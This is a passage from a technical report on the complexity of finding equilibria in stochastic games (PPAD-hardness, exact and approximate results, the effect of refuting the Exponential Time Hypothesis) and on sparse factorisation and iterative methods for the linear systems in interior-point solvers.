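Suppose two short programs link the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. Given any string, one program returns the next string and the other returns the previous one, and either can report that there is none. Each string has at most one neighbour on each side, so the strings form separate paths and loops. We are given a string that has a next string but no previous one, so it starts a path. That path must end because there are finitely many strings. The task is to find any other string that starts or ends a path.

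Checking an answer is easy, but the path can pass through a large share of the 2ⁿ strings. With n = 100, a computer taking a billion steps a second might need 40 trillion years to reach the end.

PPAD contains every search problem that translates into End-of-the-Line in polynomial time. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD translates into it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. A fast algorithm for one PPAD-hard problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of PPAD. Nobody has proved that no such algorithm exists, and one would exist if P equalled NP. But Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen proved in 2015 that such an algorithm would break some strong forms of cryptography.

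An equilibrium is a solution of the equation π = f(π) from the start of the report, where f shifts probability towards actions that do better than the current value. We can divide the space of strategies into tiny cells and label each corner by a direction in which f moves it. A cell whose corners carry all the labels lies close to a solution. We can find such a cell by walking from cell to cell through faces that carry every label but one. Each cell has at most two such faces, so the walk never branches, and the cells correspond to the strings. The terrain game has 7,044 free probabilities, so a grid with 100 steps in each direction would have about 100⁷⁰⁴⁴ cells.

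### Hardness with one state and with many

A stochastic game with a single state is an ordinary one-round game played repeatedly, so stochastic games are at least as hard as one-round games. Hansen and Nie (2025) recount in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* that finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player one-round game is PPAD-complete. With more players, finding an ε-equilibrium is PPAD-complete if ε shrinks polynomially with the size of the game. Deng and colleagues proved that finding an ε-equilibrium of a general-sum stochastic game is also in PPAD, so adding states and an infinite horizon doesn't move the approximate problem into a harder class.

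Having many states adds difficulty of its own, as turn-based games show. In these games, only one player has a choice in each state. A turn-based game with one state is trivial, because that player takes the best action. With many states, solving the game is PPAD-hard, even when β is only 1/2 and ε is a fixed constant. Two papers from 2023 proved this. Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford's proof, in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, requires a number of players that grows with the game. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang's proof, in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, requires only two. In a zero-sum game with β = 1/2, by contrast, Shapley's updating halves the error in every round.

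Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang studied a looser kind of solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the mediator. In a one-round game, linear programming finds such an equilibrium quickly. But in a turn-based game only one player moves in each state, so the mediator has nobody to coordinate. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore the same as a stationary Nash equilibrium, and equally hard to find.

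Garrido-Merchán notes that this result holds outright at constant accuracy if the equilibrium must leave no player able to gain much by deviating in any state. If only the average gain from a given starting point must be small, the proof at constant accuracy relies on an unproved conjecture, "PCP for PPAD", which says roughly that satisfying most of the constraints in a certain kind of circuit is PPAD-hard. Players can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if the mediator's rule may change from round to round, so the hard part is finding a fixed rule for each state.

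| Result | Players | Moves | Solution sought | Accuracy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | N | simultaneous | stationary equilibrium | ε given with the game | PPAD-complete |
| Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford | grows with the game | turn-based, β = 1/2 | stationary equilibrium | unspecified constant | PPAD-hard |
| Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang | 2 | turn-based, β = 1/2 | stationary coarse correlated equilibrium | unspecified constant | PPAD-hard |
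| Hansen and Nie | 2 | turn-based, β = 1/2 | stationary equilibrium | any ε below about 0.0006 | PPAD-hard |
| Hansen and Nie | 2 | turn-based | stationary equilibrium | exact | PPAD-complete |

### Building a circuit out of two players

Hansen and Nie simplified the hardness proof and gave an explicit constant. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the problem is PPAD-hard for every ε below (3 − 2√2)/288, about 0.0006. Their proof starts from a PPAD-complete problem called Pure-Circuit, in which each wire of a circuit must be assigned 0, 1 or "undecided" so that every gate is satisfied. NOT and OR gates work as usual on clear inputs, meaning 0 or 1. A PURIFY gate copies a clear input to two outputs, and at least one output must be clear even if the input is undecided. The circuit may contain loops, so we cannot simply compute the wires in order. Without PURIFY gates, assigning "undecided"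 to every wire would solve the problem.

Each wire becomes a state in which one of the players chooses between actions 0 and 1. The probability of action 1 gives the wire's value. A probability below about 0.05 counts as 0, one above about 0.93 counts as 1, and anything between is undecided. When the player chooses 1, the opponent receives a reward of 1 and the player receives nothing.

Suppose a NOT gate has an input state u, where player 2 chooses an action, and an output state v, where player 1 does. In v, action 1 leads to a side state that gives player 1 a fixed reward, such as 0.6, and nothing afterwards. Action 0 leads to u, where player 1's expected reward equals the probability that player 2 chooses 1. Later rounds can add at most 1/3 on the same scale. If u carries a 1, going there is worth at least 0.93, so player 1 chooses 0 in v. If u carries a 0, going there is worth at most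 0.05 + 0.33 = 0.38, so player 1 chooses 1 to get the 0.6. Player 1 therefore computes the NOT of u by maximizing their own reward.

The other gates work similarly. For an OR gate, action 1 leads to one of the two inputs at random, while action 0 leads to a fixed reward. For a PURIFY gate, two states compare the same input with different fixed rewards, and no input is borderline for both. Pure-Circuit remains hard when the wires fall into two groups and every gate runs from one group to the other, so a different player can control each group. Any ε-equilibrium of the resulting game gives a solution to the circuit.

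### Exact equilibria

For two-player turn-based games, Hansen and Nie also proved that finding an exact stationary equilibrium is in PPAD. The equilibrium equations multiply probabilities by values, but the circuits that characterise PPAD allow only addition, maxima, minima and multiplication by constants, so Hansen and Nie avoided the products by searching for the equilibrium values alone. Given those values, the strategies can be found by solving a set of linear inequalities, much as player 1's values determined player 2's strategy in the keep-or-send game.

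A two-player turn-based game whose rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor are all rational has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. A game with simultaneous moves may not, since the value of Raghavan's two-by-two example involves √13. A turn-based game with three players may not either. Hansen and Nie construct games in which three players take turns either to pass or to stop. In one of these, the only stationary equilibrium has each player pass with a probability of about 0.919, an irrational number that involves √2. Such a probability can't be written as a fraction using finitely many bits, so the exact problem for three players cannot be in PPAD, although the approximate one is.

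With four players, finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. If the two are nearly equal, this can require computing the square roots to very many digits. Hansen and Nie leave open exactly how hard the problem is for three or more players, and nobody appears to have settled it since.

Requiring particular payoffs makes the problem harder still. Hansen and Sølvsten proved in 2020 that, in turn-based games with many players, deciding whether some stationary equilibrium keeps each player's payoff within a given range is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. *ε-stationary Nash equilibria in multi-player stochastic graph games* gives an algorithm for an approximate version. If an exact equilibrium keeps the payoffs within their ranges, the algorithm finds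 an ε-equilibrium whose payoffs fall outside them by at most ε.

### The equilibrium at the end of a particular path

In a PPAD problem, the end of any path counts as a solution. A homotopy method follows one particular path, and economists sometimes use its endpoint to choose among several equilibria. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani proved in 2013 that finding this endpoint can be much harder than finding some equilibrium. For two-player one-round games, computing the equilibrium reached by the Lemke–Howson pivoting algorithm is PSPACE-complete, and so is computing the one reached by a standard homotopy. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and PPAD.

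Finding the end of a path can be hard because the path can imitate a computation. Each string records the full contents of a computer's memory, and the next string records them one step later. Any computation can be rearranged so that every step is reversible, which gives each string at most one predecessor. The last string then contains the computation's output, so a general shortcut to the end of the path would be a shortcut for every computation that fits in that memory. Another equilibrium of the same game may be much easier to find, but it need not be the one the economist wanted.

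### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A PPAD-hardness proof does not show whether a problem takes exponential time or only slightly more than polynomial time. To get sharper bounds, researchers have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The 3-SAT problem is to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list is satisfied, where each condition joins at most three variables or their negations with "or".

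OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both companies' algorithms run in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The PPAD results above do not assume the hypothesis, so they are unaffected. Two well-known bounds for one-round games assumed it or a variant of it, and both bounds carry over to stochastic games with one state.

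Aviad Rubinstein proved one of them in 2016. For some constant ε, finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-player game with A actions each takes about A^(log A) steps, which nearly matches the best known algorithm. He assumed a PPAD version of the hypothesis, in which the path problem takes 2^Ω̃(n) steps and n is now the combined size of the two programs. The tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a factor of any fixed power of log n. The new algorithms apply to the path problem, because a 3-SAT formula of length proportional to n can express "this string is another end of a path". But they reduce the exponent by a factor of only about √log n / log log n, which the tilde allows. They would refute a version that required 2^(cn) steps, but not the weaker version that Rubinstein's bound relies on.

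In 2015, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein assumed the ordinary hypothesis and translated 3-SAT into the problem of finding ε-equilibria whose total payoff is close to the best possible. Their games have about 2^√n actions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. A polynomial-time algorithm for those games would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√n steps, far fewer than the new algorithms need. The result therefore still holds under a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues recommend as a replacement. They prove it equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT has no algorithm with running time 2^(n^(1−δ)) for any constant δ > 0. Their rule for converting old bounds still excludes a running time of A^((log A)^(1−δ)) for the game problem. The sharper claim that log A is the right exponent, up to smaller factors, loses support.

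The speed-up can also disappear when a problem is encoded. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the new algorithms no longer give subexponential time for problems whose natural encoding takes about n log n variables. The algorithms also do not help in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version becomes faster than the best older methods only beyond about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

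### New algorithms for turn-based zero-sum games

Researchers have made progress on zero-sum games. In a turn-based mean-payoff game, two players with opposed interests move a token around a graph, chance moves it at some positions, and the payoff is the long-run average reward. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) describes an OpenAI preprint of October 5, 2026, that gives a deterministic algorithm for finding every position with a value of at least zero. The algorithm takes 2^O((log L)²) steps on an input of L bits. This running time is quasipolynomial, which means it grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. For an input of a million bits, (log₂ L)² is about 400.

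The fastest previous randomised algorithm, analysed in *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026), had a running-time bound that grows exponentially with roughly the square root of the number of states. Lu and colleagues achieve polynomial time when the number k of chance positions is fixed, but the polynomial's exponent grows in proportion to 2ᵏ, so the method suits only games with very few of them.

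Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, reach a similar result with a method that also covers Shapley's simultaneous-move games. Shapley's updating slows down as β approaches 1. Their algorithm instead keeps a cube that contains the vector of state values and shortens every side by an eighth per round, so about 104 rounds reduce the sides to a millionth of their original length, whatever β is. Deciding which end of each side to cut takes most of the computation. To do this, the algorithm splits the states into two halves, solves each half while holding the other fixed, and combines many rough answers by majority vote. It solves turn-based zero-sum games exactly and approximates the values of Shapley's games, both in quasipolynomial time.

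For moderate discount factors, Shapley's older updating method is still preferable. With 1,000 states, β = 0.99 and values between 0 and 1, it reaches an accuracy of one millionth in about 1,375 rounds. Soleymani and Farina's bound is (log(1/((1−β)ε)))^(C log² S), which is about 10⁶⁰ even if the unspecified constant C is set to 1. Their proof also requires an update that brings any two guesses closer together, which general-sum games do not always have.

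Algorithms for linear complementarity problems have improved too. Solving these problems is NP-hard for an arbitrary matrix M. *Newton Steps are Faster for Linear Complementarity Problems* (Ma, Végh and Vladu, 2026) studies interior-point methods for "sufficient" matrices, for which the handicap number κ is finite. κ is zero if xᵀMx is never negative, and otherwise measures how far M departs from that condition. For more than thirty years, the best bounds on the number of Newton steps grew in proportion to κ. Ma and colleagues reduce this dependence to √κ through a better analysis of standard Newton steps.

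Discounted turn-based zero-sum games translate into such problems, with κ up to the order of S/(1−β)². The older bound on the number of linear systems to solve therefore grows as S^1.5/(1−β)², and the new one as S^1.625/(1−β). At β = 0.99, the factor that depends on β falls from 10,000 to 100, but the power of S is slightly higher. The new bound is still not polynomial when β is part of the input, because 1/(1−β) can be exponential in the number of digits in β.

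This result does not apply to most general-sum games. A sufficient matrix gives a convex set of solutions, so a game with several isolated equilibria cannot have a sufficient matrix. Ma and colleagues prove that checking whether a matrix is sufficient is coNP-complete.

### From the worst case to a given game

A hardness proof shows that no fast algorithm can solve every game in a class, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast algorithm. It does not give the time a solver will take on a particular game, which has to be measured. For example, strategy iteration repeatedly improves one player's strategy against the other's best reply. It can take exponentially many steps on specially built games, yet *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) calls it remarkably efficient in practice. The paper partly explains this difference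 by showing that, for turn-based zero-sum games without chance moves, a variant of strategy iteration takes polynomial time on average after a small random change to the game's numbers.

Small random changes to the payoffs do not make general-sum games easier to solve in the same way. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that no algorithm is fast on average after such changes, even for two-player one-round games, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomised algorithm. The hard cases are therefore not all isolated. Games from economics or robotics may still be easier, because they have structure that the proofs do not cover.

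Sparse matrices reduce the computation in each step of a solver, which can make a large game practical to solve, but they don't limit the number of steps. The games that Hansen and Nie build are very sparse. Each state has at most two actions, and each action leads to at most two possible next states, however large the game becomes. Finding an equilibrium of these games is still PPAD-hard, even though a solver could store them compactly and compute each Newton step quickly.

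## Solving the linear systems: sparsity, factorisation and matrix inversion

Newton's method, interior-point methods and homotopy methods all move from one point to the next by solving a system of linear equations. For equations F(x) = 0, Newton's method finds the change Δx from

J Δx = −F(x),

where J is the Jacobian at the current point.

An interior-point method keeps every probability and every shortfall above zero. It replaces the condition that their product is zero with πᵢ(s,a)·gᵢ(s,a) = μ for a small positive μ, takes a Newton step, lowers μ and repeats. For each pair, the step has to satisfy the linear equation

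gᵢ(s,a)·Δπᵢ(s,a) + πᵢ(s,a)·Δgᵢ(s,a) = μ − πᵢ(s,a)·gᵢ(s,a).

A homotopy method follows the solutions x(t) of F(x,t) = 0 as t moves from the easy problem to the hard one. Differentiating with respect to t gives J x′(t) = −∂F/∂t, a linear system for the direction of the path. After a straight step in that direction, a few Newton steps correct the small error. An interior-point method is itself a homotopy with μ in place of t, as *Fast nonparametric estimation of sparse precision matrices with a priori sparsity structure* (2026) points out for a problem in statistics.

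Solving the linear system usually takes most of the computing time. *SDSL-Solver* (2026) reports a share of over 70% for large linear programmes. Games with many players can be an exception, because the solver must first fill in the matrix, which can take longer than solving the system. Each derivative of an action's value with respect to one opponent's probability is an average over the remaining players' actions, which have Aᴺ⁻² combinations in a game with N players and A actions each. With two players, no averaging is needed, and solving the system takes most of the time.

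### Deriving the system for one step

Prasad and Bhatnagar use an interior-point method that José Herskovits published in 1986. Its first stage looks for a direction d in which to move all the variables, together with a multiplier γⱼ for each constraint gⱼ ≤ 0. (These multipliers are unrelated to the objective value γ in the earlier bound on ε.) The two conditions are

d = −∇f − Σⱼ γⱼ∇gⱼ

∇gⱼᵀd = −wⱼgⱼγⱼ for every j,

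where the wⱼ are positive weights. By the first condition, d is the steepest way down for the objective, corrected by a combination of constraint gradients. The second says how fast each constraint may change along d. If a constraint is close to holding with equality, gⱼ is close to zero, and d has to run almost parallel to that boundary.

Let G be the matrix whose columns are the constraint gradients. The conditions become d = −∇f − Gγ and Gᵀd = −diag(w·g)γ. Multiplying the first by Gᵀ and inserting the second gives

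−Gᵀ∇f − GᵀGγ = −diag(w·g)γ,

and so

(GᵀG − diag(w·g))γ = −Gᵀ∇f.

The matrix in brackets is H. Once the solver has computed γ, it uses the first condition to find d. In a second stage, it solves another system with the same H to turn the direction away from the constraints.

H has a row and a column for each constraint, and it is symmetric. It is also positive definite at every point strictly inside the feasible region, meaning that xᵀHx > 0 for every non-zero x. To see this, write

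xᵀHx = |Gx|² + Σⱼ wⱼ(−gⱼ)xⱼ².

The first term is never negative, and the second is positive because every gⱼ is negative inside the region. The system therefore always has exactly one solution. GᵀG alone has no inverse in the terrain game because, after the solver has eliminated one probability per player and state, there are 16,676 constraint gradients in a space of only 8,338 dimensions, so many of them are combinations of others.

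### Where the zeros come from

Each off-diagonal entry of H is the dot product of two constraint gradients, and it is zero whenever the two constraints share no variable. In the keep-or-send game, the constraints v₁(1) ≥ 1 + ¾v₁(1) and v₁(1) ≥ ¾v₁(2) have gradients (−1/4, 0) and (−1, 3/4) with respect to player 1's two values, so their entry is 1/4. Neither constraint contains player 2's values or any probability, so their entries with player 2's value inequalities are zero.

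In general, the inequality for one of player i's actions in state s contains player i's value of s, player i's values of the states that can come next, and the other players' probabilities in s. A constraint on a probability contains only one player's probabilities in a single state. Most pairs of constraints in a large game therefore share no variables. Prasad and Bhatnagar report that H for the terrain game has 16,676 rows and that only about 4% of its entries are nonzero.

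In a two-player game, each player's value inequalities contain that player's values and the opponent's probabilities. H therefore always splits into two separate blocks, each made up of one player's value inequalities and the opponent's probability constraints, however the game's states are connected. This doesn't happen with three players, because the first two players' inequalities both contain the third player's probabilities.

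Within a block, two value inequalities share a variable if their states have a possible next state in common. An agent can land on any cell next to its own, whatever it aims for, so two states with the same objects left share a next state whenever each agent's positions in them are at most two cells apart in each direction. Adding the links that arise when agents collect objects, and the far fewer entries for probabilities, brings the total to about 11.6 million non-zero entries, or 4.2%, which agrees with Prasad and Bhatnagar's figure.

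Two square blocks, one for each player's value inequalities, hold 99% of the matrix's non-zero entries. Each block has 4,169 rows and is about a third full. The blocks are this full because the grid is small. On a 4×4 grid, about 59% of all pairs of joint positions are close enough to share a next position, compared with 8% on an 8×8 grid.

A dense matrix of this size has 16,676² entries, about 278 million, and takes up 2.2 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry, or half that if the program uses the symmetry. Sparse storage takes 140 megabytes, at about twelve bytes per non-zero entry: eight for the number and four for its position. Factorising a dense symmetric matrix with n rows takes about n³/3 additions and multiplications, or 1.5×10¹² here. A processor that does ten billion operations a second would need two and a half minutes for each step of the solver.

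The 8×8 version of the game has 359,972 inequalities, so a dense H would fill a terabyte, and the same processor would need 18 days per step. Prasad and Bhatnagar say the work per step is proportional to the cube of the total number of actions, with a constant far below one.

### Factorising instead of inverting

Solvers almost never compute the inverse H⁻¹ to solve Hγ = b, even though the solution is γ = H⁻¹b. Memory is the decisive reason for large games, because the inverse of a sparse matrix is usually full, while its factors can stay sparse. Computing an inverse also takes more arithmetic than factorising the matrix, about three times as much if it is dense. *How Accurate is inv(A)\*b?* (2012) shows that, under reasonable assumptions about how the computer forms the inverse, multiplying by it gives a solution as accurate as that of the best standard solvers, although textbooks usually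 say it is less accurate.

For a symmetric positive definite matrix, the standard choice is H = LDLᵀ. L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal, and D is diagonal. Elimination as taught in school produces both. Take four constraints, the first of which shares variables with the other three, while those three share none with one another:

```
4  2  2  2
2  4  0  0
2  0  4  0
2  0  0  4
```

The first diagonal entry, or pivot, is 4. Subtracting half of the first row from each of the others clears the first column and leaves

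```
 3  -1  -1
-1   3  -1
-1  -1   3
```

The next pivot is 3. Adding a third of this matrix's first row to the other two leaves 8/3 on the diagonal and −4/3 off it. The third pivot is 8/3, the last multiplier is −1/2, and the last pivot is 2. D holds the pivots 4, 3, 8/3 and 2, and L holds the multipliers:

```
1
1/2   1
1/2  -1/3   1
1/2  -1/3  -1/2   1
```

Three entries below the diagonal, called fill-in, are zero in the original matrix but non-zero in L. They appear because when a row is eliminated, all the rows it was linked to become linked to each other.

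Now put the same constraint last instead of first:

```
4  0  0  2
0  4  0  2
0  0  4  2
2  2  2  4
```

The first three pivots are all 4. Each elimination changes only the bottom right corner, which falls from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. The bottom row of L is 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1, and all its other entries below the diagonal are zero, so there is no fill-in. For a matrix of this arrow shape with 16,676 rows, the bad order would give L about 139 million nonzero entries below the diagonal, compared with 16,675 for the good order.

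*Linear Algebra in IPMs* (Gondzio, 2018) describes how to get the answer from the factors in three easy solves. We solve Lu = b from the top down, divide each entry of u by its pivot to get z, and solve Lᵀx = z from the bottom up. For the good order and b = (6, 10, 14, 16), the first solve gives u = (6, 10, 14, 1), where the last entry is 16 − 3 − 5 − 7 = 1. Dividing by the pivots gives z = (1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 1). The last entry of x is 1, and subtracting half of it from each of the other entries of z gives x = (1, 2, 3, 1).

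Gondzio proves that a symmetric matrix has a factorisation with only positive pivots exactly when it is positive definite. Reordering the rows and columns in the same way keeps the matrix positive definite, so a solver can order H purely to limit fill-in. For other matrices, the choice of order is more restricted. Elimination can't start on the symmetric matrix with rows (0, 2) and (2, 5), for example, because the first pivot is zero. The Jacobian of a game's equilibrium equations is generally not symmetric, so a solver needs separate lower and upper triangular factors and has to avoid small pivots as well as fill-in.

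A large matrix has too many possible elimination orders to try them all, so solvers use rules of thumb. At each stage, the minimum-degree rule eliminates the row with the fewest non-zero entries in the remaining matrix. Eliminating a row with r non-zero entries creates at most (r − 1)² new ones. In the arrow example, the rule leaves the well-connected constraint until nearly all the others have been eliminated.

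For the terrain game, the rule would begin with the probability constraints, whose rows have at most 18 non-zero entries, compared with hundreds for the value inequalities. Eliminating them creates no fill-in, because everything a probability constraint is linked to belongs to the same state and is already linked together. This leaves one square block of 4,169 rows for each player, already a third full. Even if both blocks fill up, factorising them takes about 5×10¹⁰ operations, a thirtieth of the dense figure. Sparse methods therefore help a good deal in this game, but far less than one would expect for a matrix that is only 4% full.

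An alternative called nested dissection finds a small set of rows whose removal splits the rest into separate parts, puts that set last, and repeats the process within each part. Zanetti and Gondzio (2025), in *A factorisation-based regularised interior point method using the augmented system*, use it in a solver for linear programmes, partly because processors can then work on separate parts at the same time. Their solver computes the order only once, since an interior-point method changes the numbers in the matrix at each step but not the positions of the zeros. The zeros in H also stay in place, because the variables that any two constraints share do not change.

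Fixing the order determines how much memory and time each factorisation will need. The solver can also use the same factors for several right-hand sides. *Customized Interior-Point Methods Solver for Embedded Real-Time Convex Optimization* (2025) solves three systems in each step with one factorisation, and Herskovits's two stages can also share a factorisation.

### A system half the size

H arises from eliminating the direction d and solving for the multipliers, but one can instead eliminate the multipliers and solve for d. The following calculation is not in Prasad and Bhatnagar's paper.

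Write E for −diag(w·g), which is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, so that H = E + GᵀG. The second condition then reads Gᵀd = Eγ, or γ = E⁻¹Gᵀd. Inserting this into the first condition gives

(I + GE⁻¹Gᵀ)d = −∇f.

Call the new matrix K. The two systems give the same direction, and the general fact behind them is the Woodbury identity:

(E + GᵀG)⁻¹ = E⁻¹ − E⁻¹Gᵀ(I + GE⁻¹Gᵀ)⁻¹GE⁻¹.

K has a row for each variable, whereas H has one for each constraint. Eliminating one probability per player and state leaves NSA variables and 2NSA inequalities, so K always has half as many rows as H. For the terrain game, K has 8,338 rows, and a dense factorisation takes about 1.9×10¹¹ operations, an eighth as many as for H. Dense storage takes a quarter as much memory.

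A smaller matrix can be harder to factorise if it has fewer zeros. An entry of K is non-zero when two variables occur in the same constraint, whereas an entry of H is non-zero when two constraints contain the same variable. If one state can lead to every other state, its inequalities contain all of a player's values and therefore link all those values in K. In H, these inequalities add only a few dense rows, which a good elimination order puts last. If every state can lead to one particular state, such as the end of the game, all of a player's value inequalities contain that state's value. H then has a dense block for each player, while K gains only one dense row.

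In the terrain game, K is the sparser of the two. A player's probabilities in one state share constraints with each other and with the opponent's values of the next states, but not with probabilities in any other state, so K has at most 1.5 million non-zero entries. A third option is to solve for d and γ together without eliminating either, which makes the system larger but keeps almost all of its zeros.

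| System for the terrain game | Rows | Non-zero entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, for the multipliers | 16,676 | about 11.6 million | 4.2% |
| K, for the direction | 8,338 | at most 1.5 million | at most 2.2% |
| Both together | 25,014 | at most 0.9 million | at most 0.14% |

The good order for K eliminates the probabilities first, one state at a time. This again creates no fill-in, because the values it would link already occur together in that state's inequalities. Only 647 values per player remain. Even if these form a full matrix, forming and factorising K takes fewer than 400 million operations, less than a hundredth of the bound for H. These are operation counts rather than timings, and a program would not achieve the full difference. But they suggest that Prasad and Bhatnagar's simulation could have taken much less computation with the same method and steps.

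The entries of K contain the factors 1/(wⱼ|gⱼ|), which grow without limit as constraints approach equality. At an equilibrium, at least half of the inequalities hold with equality, because in every pair of a probability and a shortfall, at least one is zero. With a weight of 1, a slack of 10⁻⁸ contributes entries of the order of 10⁸ next to others of ordinary size. This makes K ill-conditioned, so small rounding errors can cause large errors in the solution. H contains the slacks themselves, so its entries stay bounded.

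Zanetti and Gondzio deal with the same difficulty in linear programming. They add between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁰ to the size of each pivot, which makes the factorisation safer but slightly inaccurate. They then insert the solution into the original equations, compute the remaining error, and solve for a correction with the same factors. They usually allow at most one or two corrections.

The same choice of system arises in other optimisation software. Victorio Celis and Herskovits Norman (2022), in *Linear Programming with a Feasible Direction Interior Point Technique for Smooth Optimization*, adapt Herskovits's method to linear programmes and solve for the direction. Zanetti and Gondzio's program analyses both the larger and the smaller system and picks the one that needs less computation. It abandons the smaller system if that system's matrix, before it is factorised, already has more non-zero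 entries than the factors of the larger matrix.

*GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) explains that an interior-point method can always eliminate the multipliers of the inequalities, but can eliminate the direction only if the matrix of second derivatives is invertible, which it may not be in a general nonlinear problem. Herskovits's first stage, as Prasad and Bhatnagar use it, replaces this matrix with the identity, so both H and K are available. A method that used the game's second derivatives might be unable to form H.

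### The values of fixed strategies

A smaller linear system appears whenever a solver needs the values vᵢ = (I − βP)⁻¹rᵢ of given strategies. At the equilibrium of the keep-or-send game, player 1 stays in state 1 with probability 1/3 and player 2 stays in state 2 with probability 7/12, so

I − βP has rows (3/4, −1/2) and (−5/16, 9/16),

and its inverse has rows (36/17, 32/17) and (20/17, 48/17).

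Each row of the inverse adds up to 4, the total discounted number of rounds at β = 3/4. Player 1's expected reward is 1/3 in state 1 and 7/4 in state 2, and multiplying these by the inverse gives 4 and 16/3, the values found earlier. Player 2's expected rewards of 2 and 7/12, multiplied by the same inverse, give 16/3 and 4. P is the same for every player, so we need only one factorisation.

This matrix has an inverse when β is below 1, because the diagonal entry in each row exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the others by at least 1 − β. Elimination therefore works in any order without small pivots, so a solver can again choose the order for sparsity alone, although the matrix is not symmetric.

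One should not form the inverse of I − βP for a large game, because it can have far more non-zero entries than I − βP itself. Its entry for states s and s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s, which is positive whenever play can get from s to s′, even after many rounds. In the terrain game, at most 26,897 entries of I − βP (6.4%) are non-zero, compared with 228,513 (55%) in its inverse. The rest of the inverse is zero only because agents never put objects back.

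A solver can also find the values without factorisation, by starting with a guess v and repeatedly replacing it with rᵢ + βPv. As in Shapley's method, each round multiplies the error by at most β. In the terrain game, a round takes at most 26,897 multiplications by transition probabilities. Reducing the error to a millionth of its initial size takes 49 rounds at β = 3/4, or about 1.3 million multiplications. This rises to 37 million at β = 0.99 and 371 million at β = 0.999. Dense factorisation of the same matrix takes about 90 million whatever β is, so repeated updating needs more multiplications than dense factorisation when players are very patient.

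Dearing and Blevins give worst-case bounds on the work needed to solve their joint system and the older estimator's separate systems. The separate systems have S equations each and take work of order N·S³ in total, while the joint system has NSA equations and takes work of order N³S³A³. In their largest test, with N = 5 players, A = 2 actions and S = 160 states, the bound for the joint system is 200 times the bound for the separate ones. In practice, an iteration of their method took only four to eight times as long as an iteration of the older one. They note that these systems are typically sparse, which lowers both bounds. Each iteration also includes other work, which makes the ratio smaller.

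### Solving by repeated multiplication

Repeated updating is the simplest of the iterative methods, which use a matrix only to multiply vectors. Krylov methods are also iterative. They start from a right-hand side b, compute Hb, H(Hb) and so on, and at each step pick the combination of these vectors that is best by some measure of error. The conjugate gradient method is the best-known Krylov method for positive definite matrices. Others handle nonsymmetric matrices, and Dearing and Blevins suggest them for their joint system, where repeated updating cannot be used.

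A Krylov method uses H only in products with vectors, so the program doesn't have to form H. It can compute Hx as Ex + Gᵀ(Gx), multiplying by G and then by Gᵀ. For the terrain game this takes fewer than 900,000 multiplications, compared with 11.6 million if the program forms H first. There is no fill-in, and memory use stays close to that of the constraint gradients.

The number of steps depends on the condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. By the standard bound, the conjugate gradient method reduces the error by a factor of a million within about 725 steps if the condition number is 10⁴, and within a thousand times as many if it is 10¹⁰. Solvers therefore usually add a preconditioner, an approximate inverse that takes little computation to apply and brings the eigenvalues closer together. A common choice is an incomplete factorisation, which discards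 much of the fill-in.

Victorio Celis and Herskovits Norman combine the conjugate gradient method with such a preconditioner. They also tried stopping it after one step, since even a rough solution may give a descent direction. On five linear programmes, the main method needed the same number of steps as before, while the total number of conjugate gradient steps fell by 47% to 64%, with the largest reduction from 259 to 92. The test problems were small, and every local minimum of a linear programme is global. A rough direction might matter more in a general-sum game, where it could lead the solver to a different KKT point.

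Iterative solvers have difficulty with interior-point methods because the linear systems become more ill-conditioned as the method approaches a solution. Essousy and Ferradi (2026), in *A GPU Interior-Point Solver with Macro-Element Condensation for Equilibrium-Based Plasticity*, note that direct factorisation remains the standard choice when there is enough memory. In their tests on the strength of structures, a conjugate gradient solver used less memory on a graphics processor, but factorisation was faster. Zanetti and Gondzio developed their factorisation-based program partly because the older one, a Krylov solver, took unpredictable amounts of time. The factors of a matrix can also be reused for each new right-hand side with little extra computation, whereas an iterative solver has to start again.

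None of these comparisons used games, but the same reasons apply to them. Factorisation is the better choice if the factors fit in memory and the solver needs accurate directions or several solutions per step. An iterative method is preferable if the factors don't fit, or if the matrix is well-conditioned enough for the method to converge within a few hundred matrix-vector products.

### When sparsity stops helping

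Sparse methods lose most of their advantage when every state can lead to every other in a single round. Each value inequality then contains all S of a player's values, so any two of that player's inequalities share variables. In a two-player game, H still splits into two blocks, but the square submatrix for each player's value inequalities is full. K keeps the probabilities of different states separate, which helps when players have many actions, but this still leaves a full matrix with S rows per player at the end, and the work to factorise it grows with the cube of S.

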